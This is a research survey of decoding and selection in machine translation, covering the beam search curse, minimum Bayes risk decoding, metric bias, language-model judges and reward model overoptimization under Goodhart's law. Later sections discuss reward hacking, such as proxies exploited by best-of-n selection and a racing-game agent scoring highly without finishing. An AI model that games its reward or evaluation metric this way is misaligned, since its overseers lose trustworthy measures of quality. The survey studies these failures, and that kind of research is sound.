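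Wide beams still reduced quality somewhat after this training, so the end token can't be the only problem. But in Stahlberg and Byrne's test, exact search constrained to the length of the beam's output matched the beam's BLEU score, so anything a narrow beam adds besides its effect on length made no measurable difference.

The two accounts largely overlap, since the greedy penalty and a narrow beam both work against improbable tokens, the penalty by degrees and the beam by a rank cutoff. Either way, a narrow beam's search errors are systematic, because it excludes outputs that contain a token the model ranks low when it first appears. The evidence for that exclusion is much better than the evidence that it works by spreading information evenly.

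### Limited effort in other search methods

Jinnai and colleagues' results suggest that a small search budget doesn't make a method safe by itself, because the kind of search also matters. Widening the beam and looking further ahead both found more probable text. But widening the beam shortened the output, with a correlation of −0.92 between width and length, while looking further ahead had almost no effect on length (0.12).

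The effect of a bigger budget also depends on the method when the objective is something other than probability. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods that maximize an automatic score comparing a translation with its source. When the budget for English–French rose from 50 to 300 model runs per token, a beam search guided by predicted scores stayed at 85.8, while the score from sampling many translations and keeping the best rose from 86.1 to 86.9.

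A small search budget can produce very bad translations. Stahlberg and Byrne's depth-first search, for example, tries the end token first. If someone ran it without a beam search beforehand and stopped it at the first complete output, it would return the empty translation for every sentence. It would run the model only once per sentence, which is less computation than greedy search needs.

Random sampling has a different weakness. A system that draws 100 translations and returns the most probable one would almost never draw an empty output. But the copied sentence in the earlier example has a log-probability of −4.4, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one draw is an exact copy, which would then be chosen over a good translation with a log-probability of −8.0. A beam of width 5 would avoid that copy if the copy's first token ranked sixth or lower.

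## Replacing probability with an estimate of quality

Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding instead of searching for the most probable translation. The system draws a set of translations at random from the model, such as 100, and returns the one most similar to the others. An empty output or a copy of the source may be more probable than any single good translation, but it has little in common with most of the samples, so it gets a low score.

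### Choosing the output closest to the others

Ideally, a system would return the translation with the highest average similarity to everything a good translator might write, weighted by how likely each version is. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the system uses the model's probabilities instead and estimates the average from random samples of the model's output.

1. Draw $N$ outputs at random from the model.
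2. Compare each output with every output in the set, using a metric such as METEOR and treating the second output as if it were a human reference.
3. Average the scores for each output.
4. Return the output with the highest average.

In symbols, with $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ for the samples:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1, \ldots, y_N\}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{sim}(h, y_n)$$

Suppose a very bad model translates "Die Katze schläft" 20 times and produces only three different outputs. Let the similarity of two outputs be twice the number of words they share, divided by the total number of words in both, and let two empty outputs count as identical.

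| Output | Times drawn | Average similarity | Average if only exact matches count |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| the cat sleeps | 7 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| the cat is sleeping | 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

"The cat sleeps" scores 1 against each of its own 7 draws and 4/7 against each of the 5 draws of "the cat is sleeping", for a total of 9.86, or 0.49 per draw. The empty output is the most frequent, with 8 draws, but it loses because it scores only against its own draws, while the two good translations also score against each other's.

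In the last column, similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others. An output's average similarity is then its share of the draws, which approaches its probability as the number of draws grows, so the mode has the highest average. Mode-seeking decoding is therefore minimum Bayes risk decoding with a metric that gives no credit for partial similarity.

Samples from real models rarely repeat this often. When all 1,000 samples for a sentence are different, frequency can't separate an empty output from the other 999, but similarity can. The method protects against bad outputs only when they are rare, so it still needs a model that is mostly right. If 12 of the 20 draws in the example were empty, the empty output would score 0.60 and be selected.

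Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, point out that the metric also has to be reliable in unfamiliar conditions. It has to work when the references are random samples from a model, some of them poor, and it has to judge the winning outputs correctly. The second requirement is hard to meet because picking the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to select ones the metric overrates.

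### Results with overlap metrics

In their first test, Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples per sentence and used METEOR both to choose the output and to evaluate it.

| Test set | Average sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| German–English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| English–Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Nepali–English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
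| English–Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 |
| Sinhala–English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 |
| All | 22.4 | 28.6 | 28.8 |

The method is far better than a single sample and matches beam search on average, but it beats beam search only for translation into Nepali and Sinhala. Beam search averaged 29.7 with models trained with label smoothing, which is the more common setup. Using METEOR both to choose translations and to evaluate them also favours the method, since beam search doesn't optimize METEOR.

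In a follow-up study, *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) raised the number of samples from 30 to 405 and used a different metric, BEER, to choose the output. BEER and BLEU scores both rose steadily, and they concluded that the method has no equivalent of the beam search curse. Using more samples requires a lot of computation, since 405 samples need 164,025 comparisons per sentence. They got higher BEER scores with fewer comparisons by taking 1,005 candidates and comparing each with only 100 samples. No human raters took part, so the result shows only that more search improves automatic scores, including BLEU, which the method didn't optimize.

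Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested which of the known faults remain when the objective changes. When the target was a copy of the source in about 10% of the training pairs, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% under minimum Bayes risk decoding. The method also reduced hallucinations, meaning fluent translations unrelated to the source, when a model trained on medical text translated other kinds of text.

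The length bias remained, but it now depended on the metric. In German–French translation, the references averaged 20.2 tokens, random samples 20.0 and beam search without length normalization 19.1. Müller and Sennrich chose outputs with chrF, which counts shared character sequences. When they gave more weight to how much of the output matches the reference, the translations averaged 18.0 tokens, shorter than those from beam search. Giving more weight to how much of the reference the output covers raised the average to 20.9. The bias came from the metric, since the samples themselves were about the right length.

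Common words were still too frequent, though less so than with beam search. An overlap metric gives higher scores to wording that appears in many samples, and a rare word appears in few, even when it is the best choice. On text like the training data, quality with up to 100 samples approached that of beam search but didn't exceed it.

### Learned metrics and human raters

Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, which don't depend on shared words, are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. Freitag and colleagues were the first to use them for minimum Bayes risk decoding, with 1,000 samples per sentence. Professional translators then marked errors in the output, at 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones, so a lower score is better. These are the English–German results:

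| Output | BLEU | BLEURT 0.2 | Log-probability | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 34.3 | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| Chosen by BLEU | 34.7 | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| Chosen by BLEURT 0.1 | 29.2 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| Chosen by BLEURT 0.2 | 25.4 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | 31.5 | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 |

The translators found significantly fewer errors in the output chosen by either version of BLEURT than in the beam search output. Yet the model typically assigns the output chosen by BLEURT 0.2 a probability about 400,000 times lower than the beam search output, and it scores nine BLEU points lower. Major omissions, which wide beams make worse, fell from 18 to 7. For German–English, the error score fell from 0.345 to 0.272, though there were few errors to remove. This is strong evidence against treating log-probability as a measure of quality,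 because the better translations came from the same model, which assigned them much lower probabilities.

In the table, the chosen output scores 3.4 points higher than the human translation on BLEURT 0.2, yet its error score is more than four times the human translation's. Choosing outputs with this metric improved on beam search, but the metric greatly overstates how good the chosen output is.

With a weaker model, the metric pointed the wrong way. Freitag and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model about a quarter of the size. Choosing by BLEURT 0.2 raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell from 4.31 to 3.55. (For the larger model it rose from 4.47 to 4.67.)

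Using a reference-free metric, which scores a translation against the source sentence, takes less computation because each candidate is scored once and not compared with the others. Freitag and colleagues tried two such versions of COMET on the same 1,000 samples. Choosing translations with one version raised that version's score from 36.0 to 60.6, far above the human translation's 39.7, but lowered the human rating from 4.47 to 4.05. With the other version, the rating fell to 3.44. Some of the chosen translations had serious errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that comparing samples with each other protects against this, since an unrelated sentence resembles few of the others. Without those comparisons, one large scoring error among the 1,000 samples can determine which translation is chosen.

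### Metric bias

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, studied this problem with a language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, as the translator. They drew 128 translations of each sentence and chose among them with many different metrics. "Metric bias" is their term for what they found: the chosen output improves more on the metric that chose it, and on similar metrics, than it does in quality. These averages cover 14 translation directions:

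| Output | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 |
| Chosen by MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 |
| Chosen by XCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 50.4 |
| Chosen by chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

MetricX and XCOMET are both learned metrics, and choosing outputs by either one improves the scores on both. A common precaution is to choose with one metric and evaluate with another. When evaluated this way, both methods clearly beat greedy search.

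Human raters, however, who marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, generally found output chosen by a single metric no better than greedy output, and in some cases significantly worse. For Chinese–English, choosing translations with MetricX raised the error score from 2.28 to 2.93 on user reviews and from 1.70 to 2.60 on manuals. The raters considered translations chosen with a reference-free version of MetricX worse than greedy output, but six other learned metrics scored them as better.

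In one case, a customer in a Chinese text phones to ask whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it hasn't and that it can go out in the afternoon. Greedy search translated this correctly, if a little clumsily. MetricX and XCOMET picked a smoother sentence in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, and the rater gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy errors. Two other metrics, CometKiwi and COMET, scored that sentence below the greedy one.

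These results contradict the earlier finding that people prefer output chosen by a learned metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the older gains came largely from fluency. Language models already write fluently, so there is little fluency left to gain, and choosing by a single metric made accuracy worse for most language pairs. The reference-based version of MetricX does not take the source sentence as input, so a fluent mistake that appears in many samples can get the highest score.

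Metric bias can also distort comparisons between systems. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry in the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) competition that chose its output with COMET. Automatic metrics ranked the entry first for all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not.

In their own English–Chinese experiment, Pombal and colleagues used COMET to choose among just 20 candidates. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. A COMET gain of that size would ordinarily mean that people almost certainly prefer the new system. The disagreement between COMET and chrF came from about a third of the sentences, and on most of the others the two metrics moved in the same direction. A fall in BLEU doesn't prove that quality fell, as the BLEURT experiment showed, but the same distortion appeared when they compared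 COMET with human scores.

### Combining and correcting metrics

The best-supported remedy is to choose with several metrics at once. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and picked the one with the best average rank. A candidate ranked first by one metric and 60th by another then loses to one ranked fifth by both. Metrics trained in different ways tend to make different mistakes, so few bad translations rank high on all of them.

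The best combination included both overlap metrics and learned ones. Human raters judged it significantly better than greedy search overall, and it came first for five of the six language pairs. Each passage had only one rater, but the same person rated every version of it, which makes the comparison fairer.

Pombal and colleagues tried to repair the evaluation instead. On output from a system that hadn't optimized COMET, they trained a model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, then replaced the inflated COMET scores with the predicted ones. When they compared the 2024 entry with other strong systems, agreement with human judgement rose from 0.678 for plain COMET to 0.685. Over all systems, the correction made almost no difference. XCOMET and MetricX, which the entry hadn't used, agreed with human judgement no better than COMET did, so switching to another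 learned metric wouldn't have helped.

The organizers of the WMT competition also found that combining metrics has limits. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) averaged three learned metrics and the scores of two language models acting as judges. They warn that some entries had optimized these same metrics, in training or when choosing output, and that some had used the judging method itself as a training reward. Averaging helps only partly because the learned metrics tend to make the same mistakes.

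The English–Egyptian Arabic results show how far scores from learned metrics and judges can diverge. A seven-billion-parameter system ranked first and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked eighth. All three learned metrics scored the smaller system well above Gemini, but both judges scored Gemini higher. These scores can't establish which translations are better, and the organizers left the official ranking to human annotators.

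### More candidates, or training on the metric

If choosing by a learned metric behaves like beam search, quality might rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 language models and kept the one that CometKiwi, a reference-free metric, scored highest. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 English–Japanese passages per model on a scale from 0 to 100.

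| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Human ratings rose for every model, so even this much selection did no net harm. Learned metrics also kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU peaked at 16 to 32 and then fell slightly. But the baseline was a single random sample, a much weaker starting point than greedy or beam search. The annotators also rated only the two extremes, so quality could have peaked at 100 candidates and then declined without the decline appearing in the table.

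For English–Icelandic, where the models are much weaker, choosing among more candidates sharply lowered BLEU at every model size except the largest. The chosen translations often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. Every learned metric still rose, including those that use a human reference. Nobody rated these translations, but text that switches languages at random is plainly bad. This is the study's clearest sign of a metric rising as quality falls, and it occurred with weak models, as in the BLEURT experiment.

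Training on the metric can also go wrong. For comparison, Tan and colleagues retrained two of the models with reinforcement learning, using a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward. They reversed the sign of MetricX in these English–Chinese results, so higher is better in every column.

| Model | BLEU | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, not retrained | 30.4 | −3.50 | 70.9 |
| 3 billion, rewarded by CometKiwi | 22.9 | −3.97 | 69.8 |
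| 3 billion, rewarded by CometKiwi and BLEU | 34.3 | −3.50 | 72.0 |
| 7 billion, not retrained | 35.2 | −3.10 | 73.6 |
| 7 billion, rewarded by CometKiwi | 27.8 | −2.43 | 78.0 |

The smaller model got worse on all three scores when CometKiwi was the only reward. Adding BLEU to the reward prevented this. The larger model gained on both learned metrics but lost more than seven BLEU points. Improvement didn't require that loss, because choosing the best of 1,024 samples from the original model reached 79.1 on XCOMET with BLEU at 35.4. Pombal and colleagues cite more extreme cases, in which models trained to maximize BLEURT produced absurd translations with high scores.

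### Language models as judges

By 2026, learned metrics had become less useful for choosing among strong translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested how well various methods could rank eight translations of the same passage that people had already rated. On a scale where random ranking scores 0 and perfect agreement with people scores 100, the best learned metric reached 5.2 for English–Chinese and 8.6 for English–Russian. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on Cohere's translation model, also finds that XCOMET and MetricX no longer track human ratings well, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate the model.

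Wu and colleagues built their competition entry entirely from general-purpose language models. A model translates the text, then revises its translation seven times, which gives eight candidates. A judge model compares two candidates at a time and picks the better one or calls a tie. It judges every pair in both orders, since the order can change the verdict, and the candidate with the most wins minus losses is the output. The entry does this with two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, and then compares their winners. Log-probability is not used to choose the output. As in minimum Bayes risk decoding, each candidate's score comes from comparisons with the others, but these comparisons judge which translation is better rather than how similar the two are.

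The judge they chose, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 22.4 for English–Chinese and 30.6 for English–Russian on the same ranking test. These scores are much better than those of the learned metrics but still far from human judgement. It picked the translation that people rated highest 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian, compared with about 12.5% for random choice.

A judge is also a proxy that a system can optimize too far. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour output from their own family, and in Wu and colleagues' entry Gemini judges the final round between its own best translation and GPT-5.4's. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a small language model built for judging, to choose Chinese–English translations, its own score for the output rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. Larger judges may be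 harder to exploit, but the ranking test can't show that, because it used translations that nobody had selected for their judge scores.

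## Comparison with the overoptimization of reward models

Choosing a translation by a learned metric is close to optimizing a language model's output against a reward model. The standard study of how such optimization goes wrong is the 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues, whose curves look much like those for beam search.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Tracing such a curve requires a large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters, which set the standard for good answers. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels.

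They then optimized each proxy. The simplest method was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. The larger $n$ is, the harder the system optimizes. To measure this effort, they used the KL divergence, which describes how far selection moves the output away from what the language model would write by itself. It is the average, over the answers the system returns, of the logarithm of how many times more often the system returns an answer than the model would. For best-of-n selection it is

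$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score, counted from the average for unselected answers, follows the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the loss that builds up with distance. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The team chose this formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks and smaller losses.

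The gold score declines slowly after its peak. If it peaks at 100 answers, the formula returns it to its starting level only at about 5 million. Tu and colleagues' translation system fell from 35 BLEU to 1 as beam width increased from 10 to 1000. Beam width and $n$ are different units, but none of the reward model curves shows a similar collapse.

The smooth curve is also an average over many prompts. These are some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

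| $n$ | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer comes up at 10 and the proxy then abandons it, yet the gold model scores the pothole higher still. (The gold model is itself only a stand-in for people, and Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation.)

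Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. At the best $n$ for each proxy, the gain in gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, so even a very large increase in data produced only a modest improvement.

### Beam search guided by a trained scorer

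Best-of-n selection compares finished answers. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also tests beam search over the steps of mathematical solutions, which is closer to the search used in translation. The score comes from a process reward model, a network trained to predict whether a partial solution will end in the right answer. The paper compares this search with best-of-n selection on 500 competition problems, using up to 256 candidates.

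Beam search was clearly better than best-of-n selection with few candidates but often fell behind it with many. Some of the winning solutions had problems described in earlier sections, such as ending in repetitive steps that added almost no information or being only one or two steps long. A version that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worst for a given amount of compute, though looking ahead used part of that compute.

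Snell and colleagues also sorted the problems into five levels by how often the language model solved them unaided. On the two easiest levels, accuracy fell as beam search was given more candidates, but best-of-n selection showed no such fall. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-n on the next two levels, and no method helped much on the hardest. They suggest that the scorer is already mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its quirks. Translation shows roughly the reverse pattern, since wide beams do the most damage on long sentences with many possible translations.

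Guided beam search can do poorly without exploiting errors in the scorer. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which the step scores have no estimation error, yet beam search drops every output that starts with the better first token. For outputs of 40 tokens, this happens at any beam width up to about 520,000. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), where a language model scored the partial answers, more search helped in every setting. But with one small model on science questions, guided search did worse than writing the answer without search, particularly when the search was small. The repetitive and truncated solutions are therefore better evidence of overoptimization than the accuracy figures alone.

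### The upward bias of a maximum

Dalal and colleagues treat best-of-n selection as a single-step beam search. They argue that output quality declines in both because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high.

Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and the scorer adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each. The top score will be about 1.5 too high on average. With 100 candidates, it will be about 2.5 too high. In the model that Dalal and colleagues use, one candidate is correct and the other $n-1$ are equally bad. The correct one is better by $\Delta$, and every score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true quality by roughly

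$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$$

The correct candidate gets no such bonus, because it has only one score. Setting the bonus equal to the quality gap $\Delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

$$n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The limit is 2.6 candidates when $\Delta/\sigma$ is 1, 8.4 when it is 2, and 91 when it is 3. A beam of width $k$ in their setup produces $k^2$ candidates at each step, so these limits correspond to widths of 1, 2 and 9. A modest improvement in the scorer should therefore allow a much wider search.

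Their experiment compared two scorers, perplexity and a trained process reward model, on the same questions. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token, so an average of −0.40 gives a perplexity of about 1.5. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and preferring it is the same as ranking by length-normalized log-probability. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

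| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Change | Trained scorer, width 1 | Trained scorer, width 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | +0.1 | 71.7 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | −5.4 | 59.2 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | −3.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

The contrast between the scorers is convincing, but the two falls are less so. The standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so if we treat the two widths as independent, both falls are within about one and a half standard errors of zero. The gains from the trained scorer are around two standard errors from zero.

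The experiment also doesn't test the formula. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ can't be observed directly, and they infer the limits for the two scorers from the results. They also examined 25 questions that width 1 got right and width 4 got wrong, and found that the wrong answers consistently had lower perplexity. This adds little, because a search for low perplexity should find it whether or not the answer is right.

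### What noise can and cannot explain

Noise has a more basic problem as an explanation for a decline. If the noise in the scores is equal and independent across candidates, the top scorer is correct at least as often as a candidate picked at random from the same pool. If all the candidates were equally good, each would be equally likely to score highest. The correct candidates' advantage raises their scores and leaves the others unchanged, so it can only increase the chance that a correct one scores highest.

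When $\Delta/\sigma = 1$, the formula gives a limit of fewer than three candidates. Yet in a pool of 16 with one correct candidate, the top scorer is correct about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Accuracy falls from 76% with two candidates because every added candidate is wrong by assumption.

A language model that gets 40% of its attempts right doesn't behave like that, because about 40% of the added candidates are also right. With the same noisy scorer, accuracy rises from 40% with one candidate to 52% with two and 80% with 16. Dalal and colleagues describe a single correct candidate as the worst case and say that wider search may keep helping beyond their limit. But they also say that searching beyond that limit degrades performance, which doesn't follow from their assumptions.

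Independent noise can still make quality rise and then fall if it occasionally produces enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split a proxy score into true value and independent error. If large errors are rare enough (the error is "light-tailed"), true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), an extremely high score most likely comes from one extreme error, and the true value of the selected output falls back to, but not below, the average for unselected output. Kwa et al. examined two reward models whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the true goal determines whether further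 optimization is merely useless or does harm.

Exact search produces much worse translations than random sampling from the same model. For half of a test set it returns the empty translation, which is worse than nearly any sample. Independent noise would not pick out the same output so often among so many possible ones, so the model's errors must systematically favour bad outputs. The drop in accuracy under perplexity scoring, if it is real, also requires such errors.

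Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a more useful rule for large searches. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of the top-scoring candidate approaches the share of correct outputs among those with the very highest scores. With equal, normally distributed noise, that share approaches 100%. In translation, the empty output scores highest for half of the sentences, however well the model ranks the other outputs. Trained judges make systematic errors too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems each fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

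### Kinds of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways a measure can fail under optimization: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In the causal kind, someone intervenes on the system and breaks the link between measure and goal, while in the adversarial kind, another agent with different goals breaks it. A search through a fixed model's outputs involves neither, so only the regressional and extremal kinds can apply.

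Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the proxy. Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for errors that inflate it, so the goal improves by less than the proxy suggests. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the expected gain in quality is half the gain in the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that the gold score would then never fall, so something else must cause the declines in their curves.

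Gao and colleagues expect that this overoptimization is mostly extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches cases unlike those where the measure and the goal were correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keeps rewarding length when it no longer helps. They didn't test this explanation directly, but Snell and colleagues reported a result that fits it. Even best-of-n selection easily exploited a step scorer trained on another model's solutions, so they trained a new scorer on their own model's solutions.

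The empty translation is an extremal error. Among full-length translations of a sentence, log-probability is a rough but useful guide to quality, and its errors are mostly regressional. This would fit He and colleagues' finding that small gains in log-probability from a wider beam were about as likely to improve a translation as to worsen it. Log-probability fails completely as a guide to the quality of the empty output, which lies outside that range.

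Manheim and Garrabrant further divide the extremal kind in two, and translation has an example of each. In "model insufficiency", a relationship learned from ordinary cases turns out to be wrong elsewhere. An example is the end token at the first position, which the model gave too much probability even though no training sentence in Shi and colleagues' data began with it. In a "change in regime", the relationship is different in the extreme region, as it is with copies of the source sentence. Ott and colleagues' models had learned roughly the right share of copies, but most outputs that scored higher than genuine translations can reach were copies.

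A log-probability of −9 is extremal only among the outputs for one long sentence, since many good translations of short sentences score higher. A fixed ceiling on the score therefore wouldn't filter it out, and a single ceiling also worked badly against the likelihood trap in open-ended text.

### Where the likeness holds and where it fails

Stahlberg's width sweep showed that beam search meets the definition of overoptimization. A length correction or a better scorer can postpone or remove the fall in quality. The bad outputs described in research on beam search also resemble those described in research on reward models. Selection by a learned metric, which is subject to metric bias, lies between the two cases because the proxy is a trained judge, like a reward model, but the task is still translation.

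The clearest difference is that a reward model is trained to estimate quality and a translation model is not. A reward model learns from comparisons which answer people prefer, so a high score for a bad answer is a wrong prediction. A translation model learns how often translators write each token, so it can correctly assign a probability of 1 in 3,000 to a useless output.

This is why a perfect model can still have a bad mode, as the argument about low-variety noise showed. A perfect reward model can't have the equivalent fault, because its highest-scoring answer would by definition be the best one. *Utility-Probability Duality of Neural Networks* disputes the first claim for translation, arguing that seeking the mode is provably optimal if the probabilities are accurate, so a bad mode can come only from inaccurate ones. That is hard to reconcile with the copies, unless "accurate" means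 faithful to what good translators write rather than to the training data.

The two cases differ in how much a better model helps. In the reward model experiments, larger and better-trained proxies reduce the loss from overoptimization, but He et al. found no strong link between a translation model's accuracy and the damage from a wide beam.

Another difference is that widening the beam doesn't change the translation model, so the search can only uncover faults the model already has. Reinforcement learning gradually changes the language model to produce text that the reward model scores highly, and the changed model may produce text that the original would almost never write. This difference applies to only half of the work by Gao and colleagues, though, because best-of-n selection doesn't retrain the model either.

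*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the output, followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse, whereas in translation, length correction reversed most of the collapse in quality.

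### Older cases

The first reports of empty transcripts and shrinking translations date from 2016, six years before the curves for reward model overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues mention a case from the same year in which an agent trained on a racing game scored highly without finishing the course. The beam search curse can fairly be called an early case of proxy overoptimization among neural systems that generate text.

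The problem was known in machine learning two decades before it was studied in neural text generation. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) named it in *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008) studied it in programs that learn classification rules from examples. They found that scoring formulas that work well when the program follows a single candidate usually don't benefit from a wider beam or an exhaustive search. The more complex formulas did worse with more search, while a couple of simple ones improved. They proposed using one score to guide the search and another to judge the finished rule, which resembles the later practice of choosing among a translation model's outputs with a separate metric.

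The cause in rule learning may be partly different. The more a program searches for rules using a limited set of examples, the more rules it will find that fit by luck. Gao and colleagues treat such overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. The upward bias of a maximum was described even earlier, and Dalal and colleagues trace it to a 1993 paper by Thrun and Schwartz on reinforcement learning. Research on translation added exact search, which finds the model's highest-scoring output and so showed where the curve of quality against search effort ends.

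### Limiting search as a safeguard

Searching with a narrow beam produced good translations even though the output that scored highest under the objective was often the empty string. Meister and colleagues suggest calling this a blessing rather than a curse. Limiting the search was also simple and required little computation. The obvious lesson would be to optimize other proxies only a little too.

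Log-probability doesn't show how much search is best, because it rises smoothly through the point where quality peaks. In translation, researchers found the best beam width by trying several and comparing the output with reference translations, and the best width differed between language pairs. The later studies also relied on outside information. Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to pick the best $n$, and Snell and colleagues used the correct answers to choose a search method for each level of difficulty.

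A few examples can be enough for this checking. Dalal and colleagues recommend comparing widths 1 and 2 on a few questions with known answers before trying larger widths. Iyengar estimates a scorer's errors from a pilot with typically 8 to 64 labelled attempts per task. On new tasks, budgets chosen this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice, while every fixed rule he tried fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one case. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another way to tune the strength of selection and reports clear gains over ordinary best-of-n.

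This helps only if someone can recognize good output in the pilot and the later tasks resemble the pilot. Both conditions held unusually well in translation, where reference translations were plentiful and empty translations are easy to spot. Even so, He and colleagues found that wide beams reduced translation quality more on medical text than on text similar to the training data.

Dalal and colleagues also suggest a warning sign that needs no labels: a small gap between the two best scores. On one subject, perplexity separated the top two candidates by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections. A small gap can reveal a scorer that barely distinguishes between candidates, but not one that scores a bad candidate far above a good one. In the earlier example of a copied source sentence, the copy beat a good translation by 3.6.

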